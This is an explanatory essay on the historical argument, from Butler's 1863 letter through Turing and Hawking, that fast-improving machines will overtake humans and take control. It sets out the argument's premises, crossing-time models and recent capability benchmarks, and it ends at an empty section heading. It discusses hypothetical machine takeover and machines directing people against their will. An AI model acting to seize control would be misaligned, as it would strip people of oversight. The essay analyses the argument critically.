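# Fast-improving machines, slowly changing humans, and the fear that control will be reversed

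## The argument and where it came from

Machines improve faster than human beings change, because makers can alter a machine's design from one year to the next, while inherited human traits shift only as one generation replaces another. Since at least 1863, writers have concluded from this difference that machines will overtake people, and that people will end up serving the machines they built to serve them. The argument began with steam engines and now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation, planning a journey or proving a theorem.

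### A letter from a sheep farmer

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, a twenty-seven-year-old Cambridge graduate who ran a sheep farm about ninety miles from the town and later became known as a satirical novelist. Butler had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) soon after he reached the colony, and six months before the letter he had explained its theory in a dialogue in the same newspaper. Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) contains both texts, and the letter is easier to understand after reading the dialogue.

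Butler explained Darwin's theory of natural selection with cats. Settlers had brought cats to New Zealand, where the animals found plenty of quail and no enemies, and bred freely. Butler reasoned that once the prey runs short, hunger will kill the weaker, slower and less cunning cats, and the others will have the kittens. Kittens resemble their parents but differ from them a little, and they pass some of these differences on to their own young, so the useful ones build up. Nobody plans this process, and each step takes a generation, so large changes need enormous stretches of time. In the dialogue, the speaker who defends Darwin finds it credible that the camel and the pig diverged over six hundred million years, but not over six thousand.

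The letter compares the progress of machines with that timescale. Butler starts with the lever, which he takes to be the ancestor of every other machine, and jumps to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. He marvels at the "gigantic strides" between them, when animals and plants have progressed so slowly. He then treats machines as a new kingdom of nature, with species and, in time, extinct forms. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day make clocks extinct. Usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does among animals. Butler does not explain why this should be quicker, but a maker who sees a fault can correct it in the next model, whereas natural selection removes a fault only as the animals that have it die out.

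*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, recounts that the American botanist Asa Gray had made a similar comparison before Butler. Gray likened natural selection to the improvement of boats, whose owners try a new rig or rudder, keep what suits them and discard the rest. He wanted to make Darwin easier to understand, whereas Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines to ask what they might become.

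Butler answers that people are creating their own successors. They keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and this self-regulation will be to machines what intellect has been to humanity. Eventually man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler says that people on the whole treat their animals kindly, and that machines will have good reason to do the same, since they need people to feed, mend and build them. If every animal in Great Britain except man died and all foreign trade stopped, he argues, the loss of human life would be fearful, and machines would fare as badly or worse if humanity vanished. Butler knows that factories already use machines to make machines, but a "fertile union between two steam engines" seems to him very far off, and until something like it happens machines cannot reproduce without human help. The kindness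 he predicts therefore depends on machines needing people, and he does not say what would become of it once they could reproduce unaided.

Butler then changes his tone. He writes that more men spend their lives tending machines every day, that the supremacy of the machines is only a question of time, and that people should therefore declare "war to the death", destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. If this is impossible, he argues, that proves the servitude has already begun. This argument is clever but perhaps too neat. People depend on machines, as a city depends on its sewers, but depending on something is not the same as taking orders from it. Two years later Butler answered his own letter in the same newspaper, arguing that machines are extra limbs of the human body and not its rivals.

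### From steam engines to computers

In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) traced the idea of evolving machines through science, philosophy and fiction, from Butler's letter to the 1950s. The most prominent theme they found was the fear that machines would displace humanity as the dominant intelligent species. Most of the writers they read regarded the evolution of ever cleverer machines as inevitable. By the 1950s, electronic computers existed, and whether a machine could think had become a practical question.

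Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s supplied much of the theory behind the computer, took up Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. Turing asks his listeners to assume that thinking machines are possible. Intellectuals would resist them for fear of losing their jobs, he says, but would probably be wrong to worry, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. Both advantages would help them improve faster than people, whose skills are lost at death and whose successors have to begin again as children, whereas a machine could keep adding to what it had. Turing concludes that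 people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way described in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel into which Butler had worked his letter.

A year earlier, Turing had explained the difference in pace, which Butler had not done. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, with an experimenter judging which changes to keep. He compared this process to evolution but hoped it would be faster, because the survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages" and an experimenter should be able to speed it up by using intelligence.

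Turing's other forecast of 1951, *Can digital computers think?*, was broadcast on the BBC on 15 May and survives as a typescript in the Turing Digital Archive. It compares machines with pigs and rats. Either animal might in theory supersede humanity, but people have lived beside them for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer that nobody worries about it, and if it happened at all, it would take several million years. Turing considers the danger from machines much closer. He calls it "remote but not astronomically remote" and thinks that, if it comes, it will almost certainly come within a thousand years. He adds that people might keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled. He thus distinguishes being cleverer than people from being in charge of them, which the *Erewhon* passage does not.

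The physicist Stephen Hawking summarised the argument in 2014, when the BBC asked him about a new version of the computer system he spoke through. Hawking had motor neurone disease, and the system used a basic form of AI to learn how he thought and suggest his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2 December 2014) reports his reply that primitive AI had proved very useful but that "full" AI, able to match or surpass people, could end the human race. He said it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, "who are limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded." In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for this process, in which a machine improves its own design and uses the improvement to design better still. The result is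 usually called superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every kind of intellectual work.

### How seriously they meant it

Hawking appears to have meant what he said, although he said it in an interview and did not develop the argument. It is harder to tell how serious Butler and Turing were.

Butler disowned the argument in a letter to Darwin, after some reviewers of *Erewhon* took its chapters on machines for a joke at Darwin's expense. In the letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he calls the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and says that he first developed it "for mere fun". He then used it in the novel to show how plausible an absurd proposition can become with a little ingenuity and distortion. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler had argued that, because the order of nature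 resembles the divine government set out in the Bible, God created both. A month later, in the preface to the second edition (reproduced in NZETC's *Erewhon*), Samuel Butler described the machine chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy".

Butler had some motive for calling his idea absurd, since he was anxious not to have offended Darwin, and his later account is less dismissive. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880, available from Project Gutenberg), he recalls that he began with a real puzzle. If life grew out of lifeless matter, perhaps a living thing is only a very complicated machine, so why should machines not become complicated enough to count as alive? He found "plenty of amusement" in this but soon left it for the view of machines as limbs, which he believed more. He admits that he cannot remember exactly how he stood in 1863, and he places his second letter within weeks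 of the first, though they were two years apart. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, considers it debatable how seriously Butler expected readers of *Erewhon* to take the book. Butler probably thought the puzzle about life and mechanism was worth pursuing but never expected machines to take over.

His complaint about analogy is useful whatever his mood was. Comparing the lever with the *Great Eastern* is enough to support the claim that machines improve faster than animals, without picturing machines as a species. The argument begins to depend on that picture later in the letter, when Butler writes of machines as a race with its own interests that can inherit the earth.

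Turing's tone has divided readers since his lifetime. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that a sonnet by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine, and the *British Medical Journal* supposed he was not altogether serious. In 2004 Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the 1951 forecasts as "comic-strip stuff". In 2015 Diane Proudfoot read them as gently mocking people who panic about AI, though with a serious edge. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) goes further and treats Turing's irony as a deliberate way of working among people who found his ideas strange and shocking, in an English tradition that includes the philosopher David Hume.

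Turing's other writings suggest that his joking had a serious purpose. In February 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society that the "masters" who planned the computer's work might lose their jobs to it, and might defend themselves with "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report he listed, among the objections to thinking machines, an unwillingness to admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals. He said this was as common among intellectuals, who had more to lose, as among other people. In the 1950 paper he answered a similar objection, and this time thought the feeling behind it was likely to be quite strong in intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do. He repeated the joke over five years, including to specialist audiences, which suggests that he meant something by it. The joke mocks the vanity of learned people, and it works only if machines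 really can overtake them. It is less clear that Turing was as serious about machines taking control. He gave that idea a single sentence, in a passage that opens with an assumption "for the sake of argument", and supported it with a satirical novel whose author had called the theory absurd.

### The five premises

In this argument, "capability" means what a person, group or machine can reliably do across a stated set of tasks, and "control" means the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

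1. Machines improve fast through innovation. The gains come from better designs, methods or resources, and makers can copy them at once to other machines.
2. Human ability changes slowly, because inherited traits change only through births and deaths, over decades at the least.
3. So machines overtake people in capability, and the gap widens.
4. The more capable side gains control.
5. Machines would use that control against human wishes.

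The conclusion is that control will be reversed, and machines that once served human goals will come to direct what people do. None of the three authors states all five premises.

| Premise | Butler, 1863 | Turing, 1951 | Hawking, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast machines | Yes; people do the improving | Yes; machines also learn from one another | Yes; the AI redesigns itself |
| 2. Slow humans | Yes, as part of the slow animal kingdom | Only by implication | Yes, in so many words |
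| 3. Machines overtake | Yes, "in the course of ages" | Yes, soon after machine thinking begins | Yes, with no date |
| 4. Capability brings control | Yes, with human dependence as a second cause | Yes, but with no account of how | Only by implication |
| 5. Control against human wishes | No; machines rule kindly | Unstated | Unstated |

Butler, Turing and Hawking agree that machines improve fast, but they differ on who does the improving. In Butler's version people do it all, so they could in principle stop, and his call to smash the machines at least makes sense. Turing's machines learn from one another, and Hawking's AI redesigns itself. The more machines improve themselves, the less people would achieve by deciding to stop. All three writers also assume that machines will keep improving faster than humans. But a machine can improve very fast for a while and then level off below human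 ability, so speed alone does not mean that machines will overtake humans.

Butler, Turing and Hawking have less in common than the table suggests on how capability leads to control. Butler's machines gain control partly because they surpass people in power and self-control, and partly because people come to need them and spend their lives tending them. That dependence could develop even if the machines were quite stupid. Turing writes "therefore" and relies on *Erewhon* for the mechanism, while in his other broadcast he allows that people might keep clever machines under control with an off switch. Hawking does not mention control. His words "compete" and "superseded" belong to natural selection, where one species can displace another simply by taking the food or ground that both need. He does not say what people and machines would compete for.

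The fifth premise, about human wishes, is most of what makes the argument frightening, but none of the writers who developed the argument defends this premise. Turing doesn't discuss what the machines would want once they had control, Hawking predicts the end of the human race without discussing machine motives, and Butler says the machines will be good to us. Strictly speaking, reversed control follows from the first four premises, and the fifth is needed only to show that machines would direct people against their will. Butler's letter leaves it out and describes a comfortable domestication in which people acquiesce, though he still calls it bondage. Readers who share his reaction object to the subordination itself, even if the machines are kind. Expecting extinction requires a further reason, such as hostile machines, indifferent ones, or a struggle over something both sides need.

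The BBC printed Hawking's warning beside a reply from Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and believed that people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". He identified the argument's missing premise when he said that nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than its makers would help them without limit, ignore and sideline them, or destroy them.

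## What it means for machine and human capability to diverge

Machine and human capability diverge when the gap between them widens because one improves faster than the other. Butler, Turing and Hawking all expected machines to pull ahead in this way, but their arguments conflate four advantages, any of which a machine may have without the others: how much it can do, how quickly it improves, how fast it works, and how many copies of it exist.

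### Level, rate, speed and copies

A high rate of improvement is weak evidence of a high level of capability. A ten-year-old learns mathematics faster than a professor but still knows far less of it. Speed and number of copies are also different from improvement and breadth. A pocket calculator works faster than any person and exists in millions of copies, but it adds no better than the calculators of forty years ago and can do very little else. Butler's comparison of the lever with the *Great Eastern* was about the rate of improvement. Steam engines were improving quickly in 1863, but they could not do anything that needed thought.

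Speed is easy to mistake for a higher level of ability. In November 2026 a reporter gave several AI systems the English reading and mathematics papers from South Korea's university entrance exam, which students spend years preparing for. According to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 questions correctly, with a self-reported time of under five minutes. A very good student can also get full marks, so the machine's advantage here is mostly speed. The free version of Perplexity took only about two minutes but got 71 right. It skipped two questions because it could not read a chart and a graph, and it made one mistake in geometry.

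Companies now sell speed separately. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that runs the company's most capable generally available model up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Even when the model is the same, speed matters a good deal for control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might react too slowly to stop a machine that had gone wrong.

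Copies of an AI help more with some kinds of work than with others. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, AI workers that each take on part of a job. That is valuable if the job divides easily. Chess doesn't, and in 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Copies can still improve the work by checking one another. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, describes an arrangement in which one AI agent does the work, another criticises it as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The organisation found that this improved the results, because agents working alone tend to overrate their own work.

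### When the faster side catches up

The argument needs machines that start below people and improve faster to overtake them eventually. A simple model gives the date. Suppose that a single number measures capability, that the machine's level today is M and the human level is H, and that both grow exponentially, at rates g_m and g_h. After t years the machine has reached M × e^(g_m t) and people have reached H × e^(g_h t). Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives the time until they cross:

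t = ln(H/M) / (g_m − g_h)

Suppose a machine has a hundredth of human capability and grows at a continuous rate of 0.5, or about 65% a year, while people grow at 0.01, or about 1% a year. The machine catches up in 9.4 years. If it starts with a ten-thousandth of human capability, it catches up in 18.8 years, so starting a hundred times further behind only doubles the wait. Doubling the human growth rate delays the crossing in the first example by about ten weeks. The argument seems so strong to people who accept its assumptions because a large human head start adds little time, and machines can overtake people even while people keep improving.

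Machine and human capability converge until the machine overtakes the human, and diverge only afterwards. Evidence that machines are gaining on people is therefore evidence of divergence only if the same growth continues past the human level, which depends on the model's assumptions. Growth may slow. If the machine's growth rate halves every five years, its capability levels off at about 37 times its starting value, so the machine that began at a hundredth of the human level never reaches that level. There may also be a ceiling that no machine can pass, however much its makers spend. The formula also makes sense only if one scale can measure both people and machines.

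### Chess

Chess comes closest to providing such a scale, because players meet and one of them usually wins. The Elo rating system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, turns the difference between two players' ratings into a forecast. If a player leads by d points, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a player who gains the same number of points each year is improving exponentially in the sense the overtaking model requires. The crossing time is the rating gap divided by the difference in points gained per year.

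The best human chess ratings have risen slowly. Bobby Fischer reached 2,785 in 1972, Kasparov 2,851 in 1999 and Magnus Carlsen 2,882 in 2014, a gain of about a hundred points in four decades. Machines improved much faster, by about 60 points a year in the mid-1980s. Belle, a chess computer from Bell Labs, was rated about 2,250 in 1983, and Deep Thought, which began as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, was rated about 2,550 in 1988. Someone who extended that trend would have expected a machine to catch Kasparov, then rated about 2,750, in 1991 or 1992. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in a match in 1997, so this crude forecast was about five years early.

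Today the strongest chess programs, or engines, have ratings above 3,600 on the lists that enthusiasts compile, about 700 points above Carlsen's best. If that gap is accurate, he would draw about one game in thirty against them and lose the rest. Engines are clearly far stronger than any unaided person, but the exact margin is uncertain because Elo ratings measure only differences between players who meet, directly or through common opponents. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change the forecast for any game between engines. Engines now play almost entirely against engines, and people against people, so very few games fix the distance between the two lists. An engine's rating also depends on its hardware and thinking time. Comparisons between human players have a milder form of the same problem. Fischer and Carlsen played different opponents, so part of the hundred-point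 rise may reflect changes in the pool of players rather than in the quality of play.

Chess also has a ceiling, since nobody can improve on perfect play, but it lies well above the best human players. Evenly matched top engines draw so often that organisers start them from lopsided positions to get decisive games.

### Which people machines have to overtake

In chess, the natural human benchmark is the world champion. Outside games, the choice of benchmark is less obvious, and it can change the date when machines overtake humans by decades. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call "human-level" a shifting and vague standard, and the definitions they quote illustrate this. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of a machine that could far surpass any man "however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), added a later milestone,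 when a machine equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity.

Recent assessments compare AI with more modest standards. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, chose as his standard the performance of most human experts on most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 issue of his newsletter One Useful Thing, he concluded that Fable 5.2 almost meets this standard but falls well behind in some areas. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them lead its index of general capability.

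An argument about control should probably compare groups of machines with groups of people, rather than a machine with the median person or the best expert. Presidents and chief executives have power largely because of the organisations they run, which divide work among specialists, check it and carry on when individuals leave. If an organisation is a hundred times as capable as its best member, the overtaking model with the rates above has machines overtaking the organisation 9.4 years after they overtake that member. Machines can form organisations too, and a thousand coordinated subagents are already a crude one. People also have tools, so a machine that beats unaided people may still lose to assisted ones. For some years, human chess players working with an engine could beat engines playing alone.

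### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea that machines will surpass humans in overall intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make squirrels more intelligent than people. Machines will likewise surpass people in some abilities and not in others. Kelly adds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. He also asks why the limit of intelligence should be far above the human level rather than at it or just beyond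 it.

If Kelly is right about the bundle, the overtaking formula has a problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless we can at least rank intelligent beings on a single scale. The formula needs more than a ranking, because H/M is a ratio and a ranking does not show how many times more capable one thing is than another. An analyst could give each ability a weight and add them up, but the crossing date would then depend on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such total is arbitrary, since equally sensible weights would produce a very different number.

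*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replied to Kelly's essay soon after it appeared. Its example is playing center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting and other skills. Every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than the post's author, because each is better at every one of those skills. "Better" therefore has a clear meaning without any need to weight the skills. Intelligence could be the same, in which case machines would surpass people gradually, in one ability after another, with no single date of overtaking.

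This reply defeats the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it leaves open whether machines will come out ahead in every ability. Kelly's point about trade-offs is a reason to doubt that they will, though the evidence since 2017 has gone against it. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 with its predecessor covers coding, business software, protein design, simulated robotics, reading charts and several other kinds of work, and the newer generation did better in every row. The robotics score rose from 27.6% to 64.9% and the chart score from 44.8% to 73.4%. Companies choose which tests to publish, but a table like that would be hard to fill if improving one ability usually meant sacrificing another. Kelly's objection to ranking still partly holds, because even today's AI systems can't be ranked in a single order. In the same table, a Google model is ahead of Fable 5.2 on business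 workflows and behind it on most of the other tests where both have scores.

The argument about control only needs machines to surpass people at the abilities that decide who is in charge, which might include planning, persuasion, breaking into computer systems and earning money. This is much easier to defend than the claim that machines will surpass people at everything, and each ability can have its own scale and its own date at which machines overtake people. It remains unsettled whether strengths make up for weaknesses. A machine that cannot read a chart could pay a person to read it, so that weakness would matter very little. But if control also requires something that nobody will sell to the machine, such as physical access to the power supply, people could remain in charge even if machines surpassed them in every other way. Kelly's essay is most useful as a reason to ask anyone who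 says machines will be "smarter" which abilities they mean.

### How uneven current systems are

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a test to find what strong AI models still get wrong. They began with embarrassing errors that people had posted on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. A question had to be easy to explain, easy for an ordinary person to answer, and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. In one question, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

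Of the 18 models the team tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. If capability means what a machine can do reliably, the stricter figure is the right one. Small error rates also add up over a long job. If errors are independent, a machine that is right 97% of the time at each step completes four steps without a mistake about 89% of the time, and a hundred steps only about 5% of the time.

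Most of the remaining failures involve sight, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less on these questions than on text questions. Because the team selected questions that some model had already failed, the scores do not show how often AI fails at easy tasks in general. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions, each checked to be solvable by people and included regardless of how models performed on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict such errors even in very capable systems. They argue that a machine can combine abilities far above the human level with mistakes that few people would make, and that these mistakes do not prove low intelligence, just as a high IQ score does not prove broad ability.

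*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on paid work. Its 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, include product designs, architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, and the median was 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The agent is compared with a pool of specialists, and no single freelancer could have done all 240 projects well.

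In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Some agents handed in corrupted files, or eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety had measured a pass rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, and in November Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best pass rate had grown about sixteenfold in just over a year, whereas Kevin Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find evidence of exponential growth only in the resources that went into AI, not in its output. Part of the rise up to July came from the Center for AI Safety giving the newer agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and the critic described above. That makes it harder to say how much the models themselves improved, but the distinction would not matter to an employer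 who wants the work done.

How hard a project is for people was a poor guide to whether the agents could complete it. Researchers often describe an AI system by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This measure fits the freelance projects badly, because the agents' success rate did not fall as the human working time rose. They finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. They were also poor judges of the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that ranked the models in nearly the same order as human evaluators did, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% where people gave 6.25%. The organisation's explanation is that checking a design requires opening it in professional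 software and inspecting it carefully, which is also what the agents doing the work find hardest.

These projects are also tidier than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that because the tasks are so well-defined and self-contained, even a high score would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions.

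The Center for AI Safety has said that the automation rate doubles every three months, which matches the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news report, points out that the doubling cannot last, because a percentage stops at 100. At the present pace the rate would reach 100% in about four months. It can therefore measure machines catching up with freelancers but not how far they pull ahead, since an agent that did every project slightly better than the professional would score the same as one that did every project enormously better. Mazeika and colleagues also give the agents Elo ratings, which have no upper limit. They put the human professionals on the same scale, fixed at 1,000, which avoids the problem in chess, where humans and machines are rated on separate lists. In October 2025 Manus had the highest rating of any agent,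 at 509.

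## How machine capability grows through innovation

AI agents can complete many more freelance projects than they could in 2025, and no single invention explains the improvement. Gains of this kind come from more computing power, better algorithms, better data and training, and more computation at the time of use. The benefits of these sources multiply, so a developer who doubles the benefit from three of them in a year gets eight times the total benefit.

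### Where the gains come from

A language model is a very long list of numbers and a program that uses them to predict text. Training begins with random numbers. The program predicts the next word in a passage, compares its prediction with the real word and adjusts the numbers to make the prediction more accurate. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can write essays and computer code. Developers call this stage pretraining, and more computing power improves it by allowing a longer list of numbers and more text. The returns are regular but diminishing. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that ten times as much computation lowered the prediction error by only about a tenth. Developers kept adding computing power because they could afford several tenfold increases and because small reductions in error brought large gains in what the models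 could do.

Better algorithms get the same result from less computation. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, is a good example because volunteers record every improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. Each step made training only about 4% faster on average, but together they made it 33 times faster.

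Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text, but not to do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good work. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Much recent progress came from this later training. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict unseen text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and from teaching models to reason. OpenAI's models have since begun to improve at prediction again.

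A reasoning model uses extra computation when it answers a question. It writes out intermediate steps first, and it can try several approaches and drop the ones that fail. The user pays for this extra computation every time, whereas the developer pays for training only once. Developers can reduce the cost of use by training the next model on the best of the long answers, so that it reaches such answers in fewer steps.

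### Why one gain improves every machine

A surgeon who masters a new operation can teach it, but each student needs months of practice, and some will never do it as well. A trained model is a file, so once it has learned to read X-rays, its owner can copy it to ten thousand computers by the evening, and every copy will perform as well as the original. Methods spread in a similar way. Each contestant in the NanoGPT speedrun starts from the current record, so nobody has to rediscover the earlier improvements.

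Butler's steam engines also improved through innovation, but somebody had to build each new engine, and the old ones stayed as they were. Software improvements can be copied to existing machines, which removes most of this delay. Some delay remains because every running copy needs chips and electricity, and a robot still needs a body. Copying also spreads faults. Different surgeons make different mistakes, but if an attacker finds a trick that fools one copy of a model, it will fool all of them.

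### How fast machines are improving

The best-known measure of the pace is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes people time t, the agent's chance of success is

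p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes, and it cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in ten hours.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new and harder tasks, and reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, they would grow about tenfold (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

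This rate depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the measured doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied yearly growth from tenfold to seventeenfold (METR, 2026). The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the apparent speed of earlier progress came from crossing this easy range, and the newest models are now well past it.

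Other critics object to the tasks themselves. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. He relies partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a computer scores every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that the difference is growing.

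OpenAI's data support Naam on the level of capability but only partly on its growth. *Research acceleration* estimates how often OpenAI's agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to these four figures gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but the horizon still doubled about every five months. Naam's case is stronger for work that has to be reliable. The same curves suggest that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time hardly grew, though four figures are too few to be sure.

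Progress also seems slower where nobody can check the answer quickly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can mark the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

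The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It works rather like Elo ratings in chess, with benchmarks in place of opponents, so a model gains more from doing well on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record. As with Elo, only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model that scores 174 is not 16% more capable than one that scores 150, and the index can't be used to calculate a doubling time. It also omits whatever the benchmarks don't test, including most physical work and most work with other people.

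Neither the time horizon nor the index separates better algorithms from more computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth of the computation it took a year before. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations to train could be matched three years later with about 5 × 10^23. The estimate doesn't show how far the best models will advance, and it leaves out the resources spent on finding the improvements.

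Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and public estimates have typically been too high. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and a count of the operations in the final training run leaves those experiments out.

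### When machines do the research

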